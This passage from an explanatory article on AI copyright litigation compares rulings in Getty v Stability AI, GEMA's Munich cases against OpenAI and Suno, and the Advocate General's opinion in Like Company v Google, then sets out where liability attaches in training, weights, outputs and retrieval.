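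Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, can be an article, but held that an infringing copy must have contained the work at some time. Stable Diffusion's weights never had. Getty had not tried to prove that its photographs were inside them. It had argued instead that a model is an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have involved infringement, and she rejected this reading of the statute.

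Getty won a small victory under trade mark law because early versions of the model sometimes reproduced Getty's watermarks on generated pictures. Stability was liable only for those few images, whose watermarks wrongly identified Getty as the source. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", so her ruling on model weights now depends on the Court of Appeal.

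In Munich the claimant was GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany. It sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Helene Fischer's "Atemlos durch die Nacht". When simply asked for the words, ChatGPT gave recognisable versions of them. The court reasoned that the lyrics were too long and distinctive for this to be a coincidence, so the models must have stored them. It did not matter that the lyrics existed only as probabilities spread across billions of weights, because people could still retrieve them with a machine. The U.S. Copyright Office had reasoned similarly.

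The court held that the EU exception for text and data mining did not cover these stored lyrics, because keeping a whole text goes beyond analysing it. It also rejected OpenAI's argument that users were responsible for the outputs because they typed the prompts. The prompts were simple requests, and OpenAI had chosen the training data and built the system that answered them. But the court dismissed GEMA's claim that garbled lyrics under a songwriter's name violated the writer's personality rights.

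Both courts treated a model as a copy of a work only if the model contains the work. They reached different results mainly because GEMA proved that the model contained the lyrics, while Getty did not try to prove the same about its images. A photographer who could get a near-copy of her own picture out of a model might do better in London than Getty did. But the extraction experiments suggest that few works would pass such a test, and that most of those would be famous. Many websites quote "Atemlos", but the writer of an unknown band's album track could probably not extract anything from a model to use as evidence.

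The same Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, when it ruled on GEMA's case against Suno, a company whose models generate songs. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) reports that the court found infringement of six compositions in the training copies, the music memorised in the models and the songs they produced. Suno had made the training copies in the United States, so the judges applied American law to them and rejected the fair use defence on those facts. US courts don't have to follow this reading of fair use, but the decision shows one way for a court to rule on training done in another country, the problem that had ended Getty's training claim.

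Neither Munich judgment was final when the tutorial's sources were checked on 23 October 2026, and the tutorial cautions against applying them to every model.

### Answers built by retrieval

A chatbot can also use an article that wasn't in its training data, by fetching it when a user asks a question. *Like Company v. Google*, the first generative AI case to reach the EU's top court, concerns this kind of use. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, ran an article about a singer's hope of bringing dolphins to Lake Balaton, and Google's Gemini summarised it for a user who asked about it.

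In an opinion of 3 November 2026, which does not bind the judges, Advocate General Szpunar advised them not to answer the two questions about training (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). One reason was the lack of evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the articles. He also thought the special right on which the publisher relied could not cover training, because it protects press publishers against online uses of their publications and training is not an online use. If the judges agree, a newspaper that objects to training will have to rely on ordinary copyright in its articles.

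Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, discussed training anyway, in case the judges wanted to address it, and warned that some of these views were provisional. He considers that training involves copying protected works. Like the Hamburg judges in the LAION case, he reads the text and data mining exception broadly. He found that the "three-step test" in international and EU law does not require a narrower exception. Under that test, an exception must be limited to special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm its owner. The Munich court had accepted that the exception can cover copies made to assemble training data, but not lyrics that a model has memorised. If the Court of Justice rules on how far the exception reaches, German courts will have to follow that ruling.

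Szpunar was less favourable to Google on retrieval. He thinks the temporary technical copies that the system may make of a publisher's page are lawful only in some circumstances. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports his view that a provider can infringe by getting past a paywall to reach an article, or by giving an answer that follows the article's wording so closely that readers can skip the original. The facts in the article remain free for anyone to use. Reuters' *EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach copyright rules* (2026) called the opinion a setback for Google.

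The line between wording and facts may be hard to apply to news, because many people read a news story only for the facts. A chatbot could restate all of them in different words without infringing copyright, and the reader might then not visit the publisher's site. Szpunar's approach protects the dolphin article against a close imitation, but not against a chatbot answer containing the facts about who wants the dolphins and where they would live.

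Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, criticizes the opinion's economics. He counts 34 assumptions about the market, 18 of them unsourced. The central one is that publishers can bargain with companies such as Google, and he says no competition authority has found that they can. The French publishers' complaint about losing search traffic gives his objection some force, since a right to refuse is of little use to publishers who can't bear the losses from using it.

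Retrieval gives copyright owners better evidence. Like Company had no evidence of what Google had trained Gemini on, but it could produce the answers Gemini had given users, and Szpunar accepted that the chatbot had presumably used its articles. Naming the source in the answer would not be a defence, because giving credit does not replace getting permission. In November 2025, a New York judge let news publishers pursue a similar claim against the AI company Cohere over summaries that they said replaced their articles, but she did not decide whether the summaries infringed copyright.

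### Where liability attaches

The table sets out the rulings by the point at which the copying happened. Several of them are open to appeal.

| Point | Ruling against the company | Ruling for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Anthropic's pirated library | Meta's downloads for training; LAION's download of a photograph |
| Training | Ross's competing search engine; Suno, in Munich | Anthropic; Meta |
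| Weights | OpenAI and Suno, in Munich, for memorised songs | Stability AI, in London |
| Output | OpenAI and Suno, in Munich | None in these cases; Getty dropped its claim |

Copyright owners have done best when they could identify a particular work and prove a specific instance of copying. Lawyers could match the files Anthropic downloaded to titles. Thomson Reuters could compare a memo with a headnote, and GEMA could show the lyrics in a model's output. None of these owners had to prove how much a work had contributed to a model, which researchers still can't measure reliably.

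Nobody in these cases has won damages because a model learned an author's style, because a flood of AI books reduced an author's sales, or because a lawful copy omitted the author's name. The lost-sales argument, known as market dilution, may yet succeed, since Judge Chhabria practically invited another author to try it. Claims over missing credit have done worse, because an author cannot win under Section 1202 when the copying is fair use, and GEMA's personality rights claim failed even though GEMA won nearly everything else.

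The *Getty* ruling also leaves a loophole that resembles the laundering critics describe. A developer can train a model in a country where the law permits it, or where nobody sues, and then bring the weights to Britain. If the copyright owner cannot prove that the model memorised any of its work, neither the developer nor its British customers are liable for the training under Smith's reading of the statute. The Munich court applied American law against Suno, and that approach would close part of the loophole only if other courts were also willing to judge training that took place abroad.

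Enforcing a copyright is slow even when the law is on the owner's side. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020, and the appeals court took until 2026 to rule. Ross had closed five years before the ruling, blaming the cost of the litigation. Few novelists could pay for a case that long. The writers who sued Anthropic won their settlement because a class action allowed one set of lawyers to handle hundreds of thousands of claims.
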